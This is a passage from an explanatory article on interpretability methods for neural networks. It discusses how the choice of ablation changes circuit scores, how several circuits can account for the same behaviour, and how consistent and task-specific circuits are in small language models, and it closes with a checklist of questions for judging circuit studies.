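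Wang and colleagues described the circuit as a set of connections between heads, but tested it by replacing the outputs of whole heads with their means. When Miller and colleagues ablated individual connections at the token positions named in the circuit, the median score was well over 100%, meaning that the circuit usually favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. The score fell when they ablated all token positions or replaced the means with activations from randomly chosen prompts. It rose with the number of prompts used to compute the means.

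There was no standard set of methodological choices. Miller and colleagues compared seven influential studies and found that each used a different combination.

Miller and colleagues argue that these choices partly define the task. One example is a tiny transformer, compiled from a program, that outputs the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One of its connections carries only the tokens' positions, which are the same for every input. Zeroing this connection breaks the model, but resampling it changes nothing, just as with h3. An earlier study had included the connection in the correct circuit and penalised three automatic search methods for missing it. Those methods relied on resampling or an approximation to it. When Miller and colleagues used resampling to define the correct circuit, all three methods could recover it perfectly.

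The same reasoning applies to sentences about Mary and John. Miller and colleagues would ablate with zeros to include the mechanism that decides a name should come next, and with means to take that decision for granted and study only the choice between the names. Both are reasonable, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing which ablation method produced it.

The variation between prompts is harder to excuse. Even with the method fixed, scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers scored tens of thousands of percent. Scores were also consistently higher when the sentence named the giver first. A circuit can therefore average 87% while doing too well on some sentences and too badly on others, which a faithful copy of the model's mechanism would not do.

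### More than one circuit that fits

Even when the prompts and the ablation method are fixed, more than one circuit may account for the behaviour. In the three-unit network, suppose we zero everything outside the proposed circuit. Keeping h1 and h3 gives y = min(1, x + 0) = x, which is always correct. Keeping h2 and h3 gives the same result, as does keeping all three. Preferring the smallest circuit still leaves the first two, which are the same size.

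Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for this kind of ambiguity in networks small enough to check every candidate. One had two hidden layers of three units and computed exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They tried both of the usual ways of building an explanation:

- Starting from the network, they listed every circuit that computed XOR by itself, then looked for logic gates that could describe its units. Many circuits were perfect, and each allowed several valid descriptions.
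- Starting from the explanation, they took candidate algorithms and searched for units that matched their variables under interchange interventions. They tested only two algorithms, and both had perfect matches in the network, each in several places.

Two different algorithms can explain the same behaviour. For example, XOR can be computed as "a or b, but not both" or as "a without b, or b without a". The outputs are identical, but the intermediate steps differ. A researcher who tested only one of them and found 100% interchange accuracy would not know that the other would have done as well.

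Sutter and colleagues needed very flexible maps to match any algorithm to any network. But Méloux and colleagues found competing explanations even when they matched variables to plain subsets of units, so restricting the maps does not guarantee a single explanation.

Méloux and colleagues do not insist that an explanation be unique, and one option they discuss is to accept any that predicts the network's behaviour or lets someone control it. That seems reasonable for many purposes, but researchers who take this option should say they have found *a* circuit for the behaviour, not *the* circuit.

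More tests also remove some of the ambiguity. If the circuit consisted of h1 and h3, we would expect noising h1 to break the output, but it does not. Keeping a circuit and ablating the rest tests only sufficiency, so it cannot reveal that h2 does the same job as h1. How much ambiguity would remain in a language model after such tests is less clear, because nobody can list all the candidates.

### Consistent circuits, specific circuits

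A circuit might also vary between inputs, or serve every task equally. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) measured both in five open models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, using six tasks that included addition, Boolean logic, the indirect-object task and science questions.

For each of 1,000 examples per task, they scored all the components and took the top 10% as that example's circuit. The task's circuit consisted of the components that appeared in at least half of these circuits. They used two approximations based on a backward pass through the model, because patching each component separately would have been too slow. They did this once with attention heads and whole MLP blocks as the components, and once with individual MLP neurons.

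| Measure | Heads and MLP blocks | MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit (median) | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| The same, with the other approximation | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Overlap between the two approximations' circuits for one task | 0.23 | 0.16 |

If each example's circuit were a random tenth of the model, practically no component would appear in half of the circuits, so the first two rows would be close to zero. Compared with that baseline, circuits of heads and blocks are very consistent. They were also usually necessary, since in most tasks zeroing the circuit lowered accuracy more than zeroing a random set with the same number of heads and blocks.

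But they were not specific. Li and Subramani compared the loss of accuracy from ablating a task's own circuit with the average loss from ablating the other five tasks' circuits. The difference was only 0.7 percentage points with the first approximation and 5.4 with the other. We therefore learn little about addition in particular by ablating its circuit. The circuits mostly contained the same MLP blocks. With the first approximation, these blocks made up over 90% of the circuits in the two Gemma 2 models.

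With circuits of neurons, by contrast, ablating a task's own neurons damaged that task much more than ablating another task's neurons. But few neurons recurred from one example to the next, and those that did were important in most tasks. A neuron circuit may therefore include something specific to a task but omit most of what the model does on any single example.

The overlap in the last row is the number of components the two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Two circuits of 100 components that share 37 have an overlap of 37/163, or about 0.23. Circuits for two different tasks, found with the first approximation, had an average overlap of 0.56, so changing the approximation altered the circuit more than changing the task did.

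This instability is a serious problem for anyone who relies on a single automatic search, though some of it may come from the approximations, and exact patching might give more stable circuits. Li and Subramani also used zero ablation in their main experiments, but they reached the same conclusions with mean ablation.

These results limit what someone can safely do with a circuit. Even if the necessity test comes out positive, removing the heads and blocks behind an unwanted behaviour could damage unrelated abilities just as much, or removing the recurring neurons could leave the behaviour intact on many inputs.

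### Questions for judging a study

1. What exactly does the study claim: necessity, sufficiency, location or function? Causal tracing found activations that could restore a fact, but not the best layer for editing it.
2. What did the researchers put in the component's place? Zero makes h3 look essential, and its mean makes it look irrelevant.
3. Did they test in both directions? A name mover that ranks near the top under denoising can rank near the bottom under noising.
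4. Did they also intervene on groups? Ablating h1 or h2 alone makes both look useless.
5. Would an unrelated disturbance of the same size have done as much damage? In the smallest MambaVision model, it did for the block that looked most important.
6. Does the component matter more for this task than for others? Circuits of heads and MLP blocks often don't.
7. How much do individual inputs vary? A false explanation passed causal scrubbing because its errors cancelled out on average.
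8. Could the intervention have worked through a pathway that ordinary inputs never use? Learned directions often relied on pathways that researchers had planted.
9. Would the same search also succeed where there is nothing to find? Flexible maps can match an algorithm even to models with random weights.
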